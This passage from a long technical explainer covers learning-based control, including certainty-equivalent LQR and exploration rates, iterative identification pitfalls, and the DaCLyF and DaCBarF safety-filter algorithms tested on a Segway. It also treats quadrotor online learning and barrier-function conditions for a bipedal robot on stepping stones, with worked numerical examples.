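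More recent proposals replace the linear model with more complex ones. In *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems*, Chauhan suggests combining reinforcement learning with neural-network forecasts of changing workloads. This is a proposed design, so the 2018 trial remains more useful evidence of how much data a real data centre requires.

### Why a controller's own data can hide an error

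A system with one state variable shows how the third dataset could be so uninformative. Let x be the deviation of an aisle's temperature from its target and u the cooling input, with

x[t+1] = a·x[t] + b·u[t] + w[t],

where w is random noise. Suppose the controller always applies u = −0.6x. If a = 1 and b = 1, the next deviation is 0.4x plus noise. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, it is 0.7x − 0.3x, which is also 0.4x plus noise. The two systems produce identical data under this controller, so no amount of refitting can tell them apart, although they need different controllers. Variation in u that does not depend on x separates them quickly.

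Simchowitz and Foster (2020) describe the general case in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*. If the system is x[t+1] = A·x[t] + B·u[t] + w[t] with matrices A and B, and the controller applies u = Kx, then the data determine only the sum A + BK. For any matrix Δ, the system with matrices A − ΔK and B + Δ has the same sum. An episodic loop can vary K somewhat between rounds, but the changes shrink as the loop converges, and it may converge to a wrong model. Lazic and colleagues cite a 1973 proof that this can happen.

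### What an estimation error costs

For linear systems, theorists can work out how accurate the model has to be. The standard problem is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), where the aim is to minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs at each step. When A and B are known, the best controller has the form u = Kx, and engineers can compute K directly. When A and B are unknown, engineers can compute K from estimates as if these were exact, an approach called certainty equivalence.

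With random excitation, the estimation error ε generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of measurements. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), Mania, Tu and Recht proved that the excess cost over the best controller is at most a constant times ε², provided ε is small enough. The excess cost therefore falls in proportion to 1/N.

The extra cost grows with the square of the error in A and B because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. A small error in A and B causes a roughly proportional error in K, and a small step away from the best K raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that step.

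For the one-variable system with a = 1, b = 1 and equal weights on x² and u², the best controller is u = −0.618x. Suppose the engineers know a and have underestimated b by 20 per cent after 100 measurements. If the error then shrinks as 1/√N, the results are:

| Measurements | Error in b | Resulting controller | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | u = −0.677x | 0.63% |
| 400 | 10% | u = −0.647x | 0.15% |
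| 1,600 | 5% | u = −0.632x | 0.04% |

Halving the error takes four times as much data and cuts the excess cost to about a quarter. The first model, with an error of 20 per cent, is already good enough for most purposes, so there is little left for further rounds of data to improve.

This forgiving behaviour begins only when the error is small. If the true b is 0.1 and the estimate is off by 0.1, the input may have no effect in the model, and no controller that keeps the deviation bounded can then be computed from it. Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with a robust method, which designs a controller for all systems within the estimated error. The robust method's guaranteed bound shrinks only in proportion to ε, but it applies at larger errors. The robust method is therefore safer with a small batch, but Mania and colleagues show that certainty equivalence, which ignores the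 remaining error, performs better with a large one.

Some systems are far less forgiving, especially when the controller receives only noisy measurements of part of the state. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove a lower bound on the excess cost for any method that turns a fixed batch into a linear controller. The bound is

¼ · trace(H · F⁻¹) / N,

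where H measures how strongly the cost reacts to errors in each parameter and F how much information each of the N recorded runs contains about it. In an example with two state variables, a number σ sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on control. As σ approaches zero, H grows as σ^(−3/2) while the information levels off. Reducing σ by a factor of 100 then raises the amount of data needed by a factor of about 1,000. Feeding several past measurements into the model, as the data-centre controller does, cannot remove this difficulty. Certainty equivalence still makes about the best possible use of a very large batch, but "very large" can mean more data than an engineer can collect.

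### Learning while the system operates

The analysis so far leaves out the control cost incurred during exploration. Simchowitz and Foster include it by measuring regret, which is the total cost over the first T steps minus the total the best controller would have incurred.

Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm needs an initial controller that keeps the system stable. It works in rounds, each twice as long as the one before. In each round it applies the current certainty-equivalent controller plus random noise, which becomes weaker from round to round. At the end of the round it refits the model and computes a new controller. With d_x state variables and d_u inputs, the regret grows as √(d_u² · d_x · T), apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the system. They also prove that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly. A run 100 times as long has about 10 times the total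 regret, so the average regret per step falls to a tenth.

This supports both sides of the argument about repetition. The algorithm runs in episodes, and refitting lets it operate well while it learns. But simple random noise is enough for exploration, and elaborate rules for choosing where to explore cannot improve the rate.

Keeping control cost low during learning also makes the final controller worse. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) prove in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* that an algorithm with regret of order √T can leave an excess cost of order 1/√T in its final controller. Dedicated exploration reduces this excess to order 1/T. Four times as much data halves the first excess and cuts the second to a quarter. For a data centre that will run for years after three hours of exploration, the temporary rise in control cost from random inputs matters little.

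### Exploration aimed at the task

Random inputs gather information about every parameter, including those that hardly affect the controller. Wagenmaker and colleagues propose an algorithm, TOPLE, that focuses on the parameters whose errors matter most. It first applies random inputs and fits a model, which it uses to calculate how much an error in each parameter would worsen the final controller's performance. It then designs periodic inputs to reduce the most harmful errors, applies them for twice as long as before, refits the model and repeats the calculation. Several rounds are necessary because the best inputs depend on the system being identified.

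In one example from Wagenmaker and colleagues, all state variables behave alike, but deviations in one are penalised much more heavily than in the others. TOPLE reduces the excess cost by a factor proportional to the number of state variables compared with inputs designed to identify the whole system accurately, and by a factor proportional to the square of that number compared with random noise, even noise with the best distribution for the task. For ten state variables, these factors are about 10 and 100, ignoring constants. TOPLE also outperformed the alternatives in simulations of 60,000 steps, although the alternatives could use the true A and B to design their inputs. The theorems assume a stable system and a long enough experiment. The excess cost still falls as 1/T, so adaptive collection reduces the amount of data needed by a constant factor but does not change this rate.

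Designed inputs can have only a small advantage over random noise. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, study a learner that has to find the true system in a finite list of candidates. If the candidates differ only in their response to one of d + 1 inputs, random noise wastes most of its power on the other d, and a designed input gains a factor of up to d + 1. The gain is small if the candidates differ in all directions. In simulations, designed inputs identified the system much faster than noise when there were four carefully structured candidates, but the advantage was much smaller when the researchers drew 20 alternative systems at random. Designing the inputs also requires solving an optimisation problem in every round, which can be hard when the list is long.

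### Alternating identification and control in the 1990s

All of these results assume that some pair A and B describes the system exactly. In the 1990s, control engineers including Michel Gevers and Håkan Hjalmarsson studied models that are deliberately simpler than the machine. A simple model cannot be accurate everywhere, so some schemes refitted it after every redesign, using data from the new controller. They found that such schemes need not converge to the best controller.

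For example, suppose a fan at setting u cools an aisle by 4 + u degrees, since some air moves even when the fan is off. The engineers want 10 degrees of cooling and pay u² for power, so the cost is (10 − cooling)² + u². The best setting is u = 3, which cools the aisle by 7 degrees at a cost of 9 + 9 = 18.

The engineers' model, however, is cooling = θ·u. If they start at the best setting, they observe 7 degrees of cooling and fit θ = 7/3. The best setting under this model is about 3.6, where they observe 7.6 degrees, fit θ = 2.1 and move to 3.9. The loop settles at u = 4, with 8 degrees of cooling, θ = 2 and a cost of 4 + 16 = 20. There the model predicts the observed cooling exactly and the setting is optimal under the model, so the data give no reason to change it.

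The model correctly predicts how much the fan cools at u = 4, but it predicts that one more unit would add 2 degrees of cooling when it would actually add 1. The design step depends on both predictions. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds does not help in the long run, because readings near u = 4 come to dominate the dataset. Adding a constant to the model, so that cooling = c + θ·u, helps because noise-free readings at any two settings then determine c and θ, and one round of data is enough to reach u = 3.

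Hjalmarsson, Gevers and others developed iterative feedback tuning in the same decade. It uses additional experiments on the machine, rather than a model of it, to estimate how the real cost changes with the controller's parameters. Other work focused on the experiment itself, and Lee and colleagues summarise its main lesson as the need to design data collection for the eventual control task.

### When to stop after one round

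The fan example shows why the model class is the first thing to check. If the class contains the system, or approximates it closely throughout the operating region, one set of coefficients can fit both the exploration data and the data from the final controller. Otherwise, the ratio of visited to sampled frequencies in the helicopter's batch bound matters again. The data centre's dynamics are not linear, but a linear approximation was accurate enough within the permitted range of fan and valve settings.

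The researchers could sample this operating region because they knew it beforehand. They had fixed the target temperatures and restricted the final controller to the input range used during exploration, which greatly reduced the possible distribution shift. A racing car's operating region cannot be known in advance in this way, because the speeds and braking points it will use depend on how good its controller becomes.

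The inputs used to excite the system also have to be safe before a good model exists. This is plausible for a server floor, which heats up slowly and tolerates a range of settings, but impossible for a helicopter hovering near the ground without a controller. Where a temperature must never exceed a limit, the cost bounds above are insufficient, as were those for the helicopter. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) list guaranteed constraint satisfaction among the results available for linear models fitted to a fixed dataset. To get this guarantee, the designer must bound the coefficient errors and choose a controller that respects the limit for every model within those bounds.

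Even a good batch of data can go out of date. Lazic and colleagues expected that a data-centre floor that runs for a long time might need new exploration after unusual outside conditions or gradual drift, but they left open when to trigger it.

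## A Segway: learning the error in a safety condition

A Segway falls over unless a controller balances it, so engineers can't drive its motor with random inputs for three hours, as Lazic and colleagues did with the fans of a data centre. They have to start with a controller that roughly works and improve it. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) published two episodic algorithms for this situation. *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2019) presented DaCLyF (Dataset Aggregation for Control Lyapunov Functions), which helps a machine follow a planned motion. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to safety as DaCBarF (Dataset Aggregation for Control Barrier Functions).

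Both algorithms keep the engineers' approximate model and learn only its error in a single number, the rate of change of V in DaCLyF and of h in DaCBarF.

### Two error terms in place of a full model

Suppose the true dynamics are dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u. The drift f describes what the machine does without any input, and g describes the effect of the input. The engineers have only estimates of these functions, f̂ and ĝ. A safety filter needs dh/dt, which is the gradient ∇h (how fast h changes with each state variable) multiplied by dx/dt. Adding and subtracting the estimates gives

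dh/dt = ∇h·(f̂ + ĝ·u) + ∇h·(f − f̂) + ∇h·(g − ĝ)·u

= nominal estimate + b(x) + a(x)·u.

The term b(x) is the error in the drift as it affects h, and a(x) is the corresponding error in the effect of the input.

The car with an unexpected trailer illustrates the two terms. In that example, h = D − τ·v with τ = 2 seconds, and the model uses a mass of 1,500 kilograms when the true mass is 2,000. If the model's drag is correct, then a = 2·(1/1,500 − 1/2,000) = 1/3,000 and b = −F(v)/3,000. For a net braking force of 3,750 newtons, the two terms add up to −1.25 metres per second, the rate at which h fell in the example. A headwind missing from the model would change b but not a.

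The Segway's state consists of its position, velocity, tilt and tilt rate, and its one input is the motor voltage. Velocity and tilt rate are by definition the rates of change of position and tilt, so a model can only be wrong about the two accelerations. Each acceleration has a drift error and an input error, which makes four unknown functions. Taylor and colleagues reduce them to two, a and b. The reduction is larger for robots with more accelerations and motors. A robot with ten uncertain accelerations and four motors has 50 unknown functions, but only five remain in dh/dt.

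Although there are fewer outputs to learn, a and b can still be complicated functions that depend on every state variable. Learning them avoids fitting errors that don't affect the condition, such as an error in the Segway's forward acceleration when the limit concerns only its tilt. However, each pair of functions is useful for only one h. A new limit requires a new fit, although the old recordings can supply the data, and a machine with several limits needs a pair for each. The functions also cannot predict a whole trajectory, so a planner that looks several seconds ahead still needs a dynamics model.

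### DaCBarF step by step

The engineers supply the function h, the nominal estimate of dh/dt, a set of possible starting states, and a nominal controller. They also choose the number of episodes and give each one a trust weight w between 0 and 1, which may not decrease from one episode to the next. The dataset starts empty. Every episode follows the same steps.

1. Draw a starting state.
2. Run the controller from the previous episode and record the states and inputs. The first episode uses the nominal controller.
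3. Calculate h along the recording, and estimate dh/dt from the differences between successive values.
4. Add these records to the dataset.
5. Fit two functions, â and b̂, to the whole dataset so that the nominal estimate + b̂(x) + â(x)·u comes as close as possible to the measured dh/dt.
6. Build a new safety filter, which applies the input closest to the desired one that satisfies nominal estimate + b̂(x) + â(x)·u ≥ −α(h).
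7. Blend the two controllers: u = (1 − w)·u_nominal + w·u_learned.

The fit in step 5 always corrects the original estimate, not the one from the previous episode, so a bad fit does not carry over directly. It can still affect the next dataset through the controller. The loop ends with step 7, so it never runs the final controller, which engineers have to test separately.

Step 3 is sensitive to measurement noise. If a sensor takes 100 readings a second and each value of h is off by up to 0.001, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.002. Dividing by the interval of 0.01 seconds turns this into an error of 0.2 in dh/dt. Smoothing the recording reduces the noise but can also flatten fast changes.

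Unlike DAgger, DaCBarF has no expert to show it which input would have been best. It learns from the measured dh/dt, and the quadratic program uses what it has learned to choose an input. These measurements are easy to collect, but each one shows only the effect of the input that the machine received.

DaCBarF also uses the same loop as the helicopter scheme, but the scheme's theorem does not apply to it because DaCBarF has no fixed exploration distribution and its neural networks have a non-convex loss. Taylor and colleagues list convergence guarantees for DaCLyF as future work. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the group, relates the remaining learning error to the loss of safety, but it does not show that the loop makes the error small.

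### What the trust weights do

The trust weights slow the distribution shift that each new filter causes. Taylor and colleagues choose the weights by rule of thumb, not from an estimate of the networks' accuracy.

Because the input enters dh/dt linearly, the blended controller's dh/dt is the weighted average of the two controllers' rates. Suppose that at the edge of the safe set the nominal filter lets h fall at 1.25 per second, as in the trailer example, and a perfectly learned filter would hold it steady. Then h falls at 1.0 per second with a trust weight of 0.2 and at 0.25 per second with a weight of 0.8, and it stops falling only with a weight of 1.

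If the networks are so wrong that their filter would let h fall at 5 per second, a weight of 0.2 limits the fall to 2.0 per second. A low weight therefore protects the machine against a bad fit but leaves most of the fault that learning was meant to correct. In the Segway experiments, the nominal safety filter was unsafe, so even a very low weight could not keep the machine inside the safe set.

DaCLyF uses another form of the same blend. It starts with the input from a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which is a PID controller without the accumulated-error term and needs no dynamics model. A quadratic program calculates how much to add to this input so that V decreases fast enough, and the algorithm multiplies the addition by the trust weight.

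### Separating the drift error from the input error

Data from a fixed controller leave the same ambiguity between a and b as between the matrices A and B in the previous section. Suppose that in a certain state the controller always applies u = 2, and the measured dh/dt is 0.4 lower than the nominal estimate. Both a = 0, b = −0.4 and a = −0.2, b = 0 fit the data. If the next controller applies u = −1 in this state, the first pair predicts an error of −0.4 and the second an error of +0.2. If the first pair is correct, a filter that uses the second overestimates dh/dt by 0.6 and can approve an unsafe input.

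DaCLyF resolves the ambiguity by adding random noise to the input at every time step. Taylor and colleagues compare this to persistent excitation in classical system identification. They scale the noise to the size of the controller's input so that it does not overwhelm the control signal. The algorithm therefore explores least where that input is small.

*Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a machine with m inputs, only m + 1 suitably different input vectors are enough to bound both errors in every state. For a Segway with one motor voltage, two different voltages are enough. The result assumes that engineers know how quickly the errors can change from one state to another. The bound may be very large in a state far from the data, so a tight bound requires different inputs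 near every state that matters.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor was much weaker near the upright position than the model predicted. The data covered a grid of tilts and tilt rates, with two input values per grid point in one dataset and six in another. The controllers built from the two datasets performed almost identically at stabilising the pendulum and keeping it inside a safe set, while a controller that relied on the model alone failed at both tasks. For this pendulum, covering many states mattered more than trying many inputs at each one. However, the grid had only two dimensions, and starting from any chosen grid point is much harder on a real machine than in a simulator.

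The DaCBarF experiments, as Taylor and colleagues describe them, did not add noise. The simulated episodes still provide some variation, because the blend changes between episodes and can apply different inputs in similar states. The later study *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (2021) learns the combined error as one function of the state instead of separating its parts.

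### When h is no longer a barrier function

Taylor and colleagues assume that if h is a control barrier function for the nominal model, it is also one for the real machine. They make this assumption because better estimates of a and b do not give the machine stronger motors or brakes.

Limited inputs can make this false. Suppose the car's brakes can deliver at most 12,000 newtons. In the model, this force decelerates the 1,500-kilogram car at 8 metres per second squared, but with the trailer the deceleration is only 6. If the safety condition requires a deceleration of 7 in some state, h is a barrier function for the model but not for the car. The quadratic program then has no solution in that state, even with perfect knowledge of a and b.

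The theory in the DaCBarF paper allows inputs of any size, which makes the assumption much weaker. The input only has to affect dh/dt on the real machine wherever it does in the model. This is reasonable for a Segway with the wrong mass, since its motor still turns the wheel and tilts the body. But the Segway's input is a percentage of its battery voltage and cannot exceed 100%. The paper does not show that full voltage is enough everywhere along the edge of the safe set.

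The learned functions can also leave the program without a solution, even though the real motor works. This can happen if â cancels the nominal effect of the input in some state, because the motor then has no influence on h there in the corrected model. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019) have to exclude this case by assumption in *A Control Lyapunov Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection to State Stability*.

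### The Segway experiments

Taylor and colleagues tested DaCLyF in simulation, and DaCBarF both in simulation and on a modified Segway.

| | DaCLyF, simulated | DaCBarF, simulated | DaCBarF, real Segway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | follow a planned tilt | limit tilt and tilt rate | limit tilt rate |
| Parameter errors | up to 10% | up to 15% | those of the real machine |
| Data-collecting runs | 20 | 10 | 3 |
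| Trust weight | 0.01 to 0.99, S-shaped rise | linear rise | 1, after the last run |
| Added noise | 20%, later fading to 0 | none described | none described |

In the DaCLyF simulation, a controller based on the inaccurate model failed to follow the planned motion, and the Segway ended the run tilted in the wrong direction. The PD controller did better, and after 20 episodes of learning a correction, the Segway followed the motion clearly better than with the PD controller alone. The noise reached up to 20 per cent of the controller's own input in either direction during the first ten episodes, then faded to zero over the last ten.

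Taylor and colleagues had to relax the condition on V near the planned motion. The gradient of V approaches zero there, and so does a, which means a fit with a small absolute error can have a large relative error. They let the controller violate the condition with a penalty that shrinks near the target. This task can tolerate a small tracking error, but a hard safety limit can't be relaxed in the same way.

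They ran the whole process ten times and tested the controller without noise after each episode. Average tracking improved steadily over the last episodes, and the results of the ten repetitions stayed close together. The repetitions show that the outcome depends little on the random noise or on how the networks were initialized, but because the Segway's parameters were fixed throughout, they do not show how well the method works on a Segway with different errors. There is a little more evidence in the companion paper on projection to state stability, where Taylor and colleagues applied DaCLyF to a simulated pendulum with errors of up to 30 per cent in its mass and length, and it again improved on a PD controller.

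The steady improvement is weak evidence for the benefit of more data, because the trust weight rose at the same time. Early controllers barely differed from the PD controller, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to the small weights. If the S-shaped rise was a standard logistic curve, the weight was about 0.07 in the fifth episode and 0.90 in the fifteenth. The dataset only tripled over the same period. Even an accurate model would have had almost no visible effect after five episodes. Testing the fit from every episode at the same trust weight would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the weight.

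Neither paper compares the loop with a single batch of equal size. For DaCLyF, the comparison could have been one fit to data from 20 runs of the PD controller with noise. The early, low-weight episodes already come close to this. Taylor and colleagues suggest that repetition should help because a baseline controller may never reach the states where an accurate model is needed. The helicopter experiments tested the corresponding claim with equal amounts of data, but the Segway experiments did not.

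In the DaCBarF simulation, the safe set was

h = ½·(θ_max² − (θ − θ_e)² − c·(dθ/dt)²) ≥ 0,

where θ is the tilt, θ_e the tilt at which the Segway balances and c a constant that sets the importance of the tilt rate. The filter based on the inaccurate model let the Segway leave this set. After ten episodes from different starting states, the learned filter kept it inside in the run that Taylor and colleagues present. They give no violation count for the ten training runs and no success rate over many test runs.

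The test on the real Segway was essentially one-shot learning rather than episodic learning. The Segway followed a given speed profile three times under the filter based on the original model, and the researchers then trained the networks once on the combined data. They installed the learned filter with a trust weight of 1 because they wanted the change to be noticeable. With the original filter, the Segway had exceeded the tilt-rate limit about three seconds into the run shown, but it stayed within the limit with the learned one. This is valuable evidence that learning a and b can correct a real safety filter.

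It was not safe during learning either, because the researchers had chosen a speed profile that made the original filter break the limit. Briefly exceeding the tilt-rate limit does little harm to a Segway that keeps its balance. The limit also does not restrict the tilt itself, so a Segway could stay within it and still fall over slowly.

### A one-dimensional example

A small system makes it possible to calculate what the Segway experiments leave open. Let

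dx/dt = x²/2 + u,

with a safety limit at x = 1. The engineers' model is dx/dt = u. It leaves out the drift x²/2, which pushes the state towards the limit and grows along the way. With h = 1 − x, the true rate is dh/dt = −u − x²/2, so a = 0 and b(x) = −x²/2. To keep the example simple, the engineers know that a is zero, and they learn the drift as a single constant k. With α(h) = 4h, the filter allows every input with

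u ≤ 4·(1 − x) − k.

The desired input always pushes hard towards the limit, so the filter applies the largest input it allows. The state comes to rest where the drift and this input cancel, at

x = 4 − √(8 + 2k).

Without learning, k = 0 and the state rests at 1.172, well past the limit. Suppose the engineers first collect a batch of data evenly spread between x = 0 and x = 0.5. The average drift there is 0.042, and with the new filter the state rests at 1.157. The batch is safe to collect but barely improves the filter, because the drift at the limit is 0.5, much larger than the batch average.

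Once the loop starts, each rollout adds the drift at its resting point. One version averages the first batch and all rollouts, weighting each equally, and another keeps only the newest rollout.

| Controller fitted after | Resting point, all data | Resting point, newest data only |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 1.157 | 1.157 |
| 1 rollout | 1.049 | 0.944 |
| 2 rollouts | 1.027 | 1.018 |
| 3 rollouts | 1.018 | 0.994 |

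The drift at x = 1.157 is 0.669. Averaging it with the 0.042 from the first batch gives k = 0.355, which is still too low. The old data are accurate for their own region, but a constant cannot fit both regions, so they pull the estimate away from the value needed at the limit. Their influence fades so slowly that reducing the overshoot to 0.001 takes about 30 more rollouts, and the state passes the limit in every one of them.

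With only the newest data, the estimate k = 0.669 is too high, so the next controller stops early, at 0.944. The drift is weaker there, so the following estimate is too low and the state passes the limit again. Each error is about a third as large as the one before, and two more rollouts bring the state within 0.001 of the limit. This version learns faster in this example, but its controllers alternate between too cautious and unsafe, so an engineer who stopped after the wrong episode would install an unsafe one.

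A better model class removes the conflict. If the engineers model the drift as θ·x² and there is no noise, the first batch gives θ = 1/2 exactly. The state then approaches the limit without crossing it, and they need no more data. A straight line, k₀ + k₁·x, lies between these cases. The state comes to rest at 1.084 when the line is fitted to the first batch, and at 0.993 when it is fitted to all the data after one more rollout. The line can follow the drift well enough in both regions, so the old data do much less harm.

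The neural networks in DaCBarF are more flexible than a line, so old data from distant states should distort them less. But many flexible curves agree with x²/2 between 0 and 0.5 and differ widely at 1. The formula θ·x² works with the first batch because the engineers already know the shape of the drift. Without that knowledge, the network needs data from near the limit, and the controllers that collect these data have the least reliable models.

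A provisional limit can reduce the danger. If the engineers use h = 0.8 − x for the first rollout after the batch, the state comes to rest at 0.888 under the constant model, which is past the provisional limit but short of the real one. If they then moved straight back to the real limit, the state would rest at 1.035 even with the newest data, so they would have to move the provisional limit in several small steps. Before the first run, they would also need some idea of how large the overshoot could be.

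### Keeping only the newest data on a quadrotor

In the example the drift never changes, and old data are harmful only because the model is too simple. If a machine's surroundings change, old data can be wrong for the present even if the model class is rich. In *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025) say that DaCBarF needs training before deployment and therefore fails under unfamiliar disturbances. They also criticise its dependence on noisy derivatives. Their method trains a network on recorded states and inputs while the machine is running, and fits predicted states instead of measured values of dh/dt.

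They tested it on a 38-gram quadrotor that had to stay at least 1 metre from a point. The planned path was a circle of radius 0.8 metres around that point, so the filter had to keep pushing the quadrotor outwards, and a fan blew across part of the route at 18 kilometres per hour. One version of the controller started without any training and learned from the newest 10 seconds of data. Another learned once from 350 seconds of data recorded under the ordinary filter. The figures are averages over ten trials for the parts of the route where the wind had the most effect.

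| Controller | Time past the limit | Lowest h | Distance from the boundary after the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter without learning | 31.1% | −0.34 | 8.3 cm |
| Newest 10 seconds | 35.3% | −0.55 | 4.3 cm |
| One batch of 350 seconds | 15.9% | −0.24 | 4.2 cm |

The version trained on the single batch was clearly safer overall, mainly because the other version had to learn while running. After the first minute, both stayed about equally close to the boundary. The comparison does not isolate the effect of discarding old data, because the batch was 35 times as large as the window and was collected with a different controller.

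Simulations by Pan and colleagues show another danger of learning during operation. When a disturbance pushed the robot away from the forbidden region, the robot never entered the region with a filter that did not learn, but spent 37.7 per cent of the time there with one that learned from the newest data. The disturbance had given the robot an accidental safety margin, and the learned correction removed that margin before the model was accurate.

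When the disturbance alternated between pushing and pulling, a model trained on one batch was in violation 68.5 per cent of the time, against 52.3 per cent for the version with the newest data. Yet the one-batch model's worst violation was much smaller, with a lowest h of −0.91 instead of −2.98. The share of time in violation is a poor measure of danger on its own, because a controller that follows the boundary closely can be slightly in violation half the time.

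Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, add a safety margin while the model is still inaccurate. After each refit, the computer compares the new model's predictions with data recorded since then. It uses the size of the recent errors to calculate a range that should contain the true disturbance with a chosen probability. The filter must then satisfy the safety condition for every disturbance in this range. The range is wide and the controller cautious when the model is poor, and the range shrinks as predictions improve.

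In simulation, this method had no violations under the pushing, pulling or alternating disturbance, even while learning. The chosen probability was only 60 per cent, so the results were much better than the guarantee. During the first ten seconds, the range often failed to cover the disturbance as intended, which is a reason to collect a reasonable amount of data before switching to the first learned model.

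Those results used an approximate range, calculated from differences between successive measurements. The paper also derives a range that avoids this approximation but requires limits on how fast the disturbance and the state can change. With this range, the robot stayed an average of 1.10 metres from the obstacle under the pulling disturbance, compared with 0.16 metres for the approximate range. A filter without a learned model, which allowed for the worst disturbance estimated from the data, kept it 1.61 metres away.

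To train a version before deployment, Pan and colleagues used a short episodic loop on a real quadrotor. They recorded 150 seconds of flight under the filter that allows for the worst disturbance and trained a network on this recording. They then flew another 150 seconds with the learned filter and adjusted the network using the new data. The second recording contains the states that the new controller visits, which the three Segway runs could not provide. The first recording also came from a deliberately cautious controller, whereas the Segway researchers collected their data under a filter they knew would break the limit.

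## A walking robot on stepping stones: how model error widens the region of possible states

A learned model keeps some error however many episodes the loop runs, so a safety filter that relies on the model can let the machine leave the safe set. In 2020 Taylor and colleagues bounded how far outside it can go, with a result called projection-to-state safety. If the filter's prediction of dh/dt is never off by more than some number δ, the state stays inside a larger set whose size depends on δ.

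### From an error in dh/dt to a distance

Suppose the filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −k·h on the model, where k is a positive constant. If the model overestimates dh/dt by at most δ, the real machine satisfies only the weaker condition

dh/dt ≥ −k·h − δ.

Now let z = h + δ/k. Since δ/k is constant, z changes at the same rate as h, and substituting h = z − δ/k gives dz/dt ≥ −k·z. This is the usual barrier condition, so z never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore always satisfies

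h ≥ −δ/k.

The bound exists because the filter pushes back harder the further the state strays. At h = −δ/k it demands a recovery rate of δ, just enough to cancel the error. (The inequality that Taylor and colleagues print with their experiments lacks the minus sign, but the derivation requires it.)

The one-dimensional system from the Segway section provides a check on the formula. It had k = 4, a limit at x = 1, and a drift of x²/2 that the model left out. Without learning, the state came to rest at x = 1.172. The drift there is 0.686, and 0.686/4 = 0.172, which equals the overshoot. Using the drift at the limit, 0.5, would give an overshoot of only 0.125. So δ has to cover the error throughout the larger set, but the size of that set depends on δ.

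A larger k reduces the overshoot. With k = 8 the state would rest at 1.072. But a larger k also makes the filter intervene later and need stronger corrections, which a real motor may not be able to deliver. Learning reduces δ instead. Once the filter uses the estimates â and b̂, only the remaining error (b − b̂) + (a − â)·u matters, and halving its largest value halves the bound.

The idea grew out of input-to-state safety, which *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) defined for a disturbance d added to the controller's input. One example in the paper is the system dx/dt = −x + x²·u, where x must not exceed 2. The input u = 0 is safe because a positive x then decays towards zero. But with a constant disturbance of 1, the state at x = 2 moves outwards at a rate of −2 + 4 = 2 and never comes back. The disturbance stays small, but its effect on dh/dt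 is x², which grows as x increases. Kolathaya and Ames add the term −x² to the controller and prove that h ≥ −d²/4, so x cannot exceed 2.25 when d = 1.

Projection-to-state safety directly bounds the error in dh/dt. Taylor and colleagues introduced this kind of projection in 2019 for Lyapunov functions, to limit how far a system can remain from its goal. The approach suits DaCBarF, which already learns errors in dh/dt. However, engineers must still show that a finite δ exists, and it does not in the example with u = 0.

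### Measuring the error on a Segway

Taylor and colleagues applied the result to a Segway after several training episodes. In a simulation with sensor noise and input delay, the Segway had to stay within one metre of its starting point. No simple formula describes a suitable h for that limit, so the computer calculated h at every time step by simulating a backup controller forward in time. On the real Segway, the safe set was an ellipse of tilts and tilt rates around the balanced state, and the planned motion would have quickly tipped it over without a filter.

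After training, the researchers ran the Segway once more with the learned filter. From the recording, they calculated the error in dh/dt at each moment for the original model and the model with the learned terms. In both tests, the learned terms reduced the largest error and so raised the lower bound on h. The measured h stayed above the bound, usually by a wide margin, because the bound is calculated as if the largest error of the whole run occurred at every moment.

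This falls short of a guarantee because the theorem needs a δ that holds in every state the machine might reach, and the researchers measured theirs afterwards along a single trajectory. The bound follows from the errors recorded on that trajectory, so h had to stay above −δ/k there, apart from measurement errors. A different run could produce a larger δ. The comparison with the original model also uses the states that the learned filter visited, but the original filter would have taken the Segway through different states. Taylor and colleagues list methods for estimating the worst error from data as future work.

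### Where the foot may land

A robot walking on stepping stones can fall if it misplaces a foot by a few centimetres. In *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues extended the method to AMBER-3M, a two-legged robot 137 centimetres tall and weighing 22 kilograms. They describe their work as the first experiment to use control barrier functions for safety on a biped.

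AMBER-3M moves only forwards and backwards in a vertical plane. It has motors at its hips and knees, but it has point feet and no ankle motors to stop its body from tipping over. It has to keep walking to stay upright, and each step must end on a stone.

The controller surrounds each stone's centre with a virtual stone, which is wide at the start of the step and shrinks to the specified width by the time the foot lands. If F is the horizontal position of the moving foot, O the centre of the stone and R the virtual stone's current half-width, the conditions for the two edges are

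h₁ = R − (O − F) ≥ 0 and h₂ = R + (O − F) ≥ 0.

With a stone 8 centimetres wide, R ends 4 centimetres from the centre. A foot that lands 5 centimetres beyond the centre has h₂ = −1 centimetre, so it is 1 centimetre past the edge.

Motor torques change the foot's acceleration, not its speed, so the input does not appear in dh/dt. The researchers therefore apply the filter to a different function,

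h_e = dh/dt + c·h,

where c is a positive constant. The rate of change of h_e does depend on the torques. And as long as h_e ≥ 0, h satisfies dh/dt ≥ −c·h and stays non-negative too.

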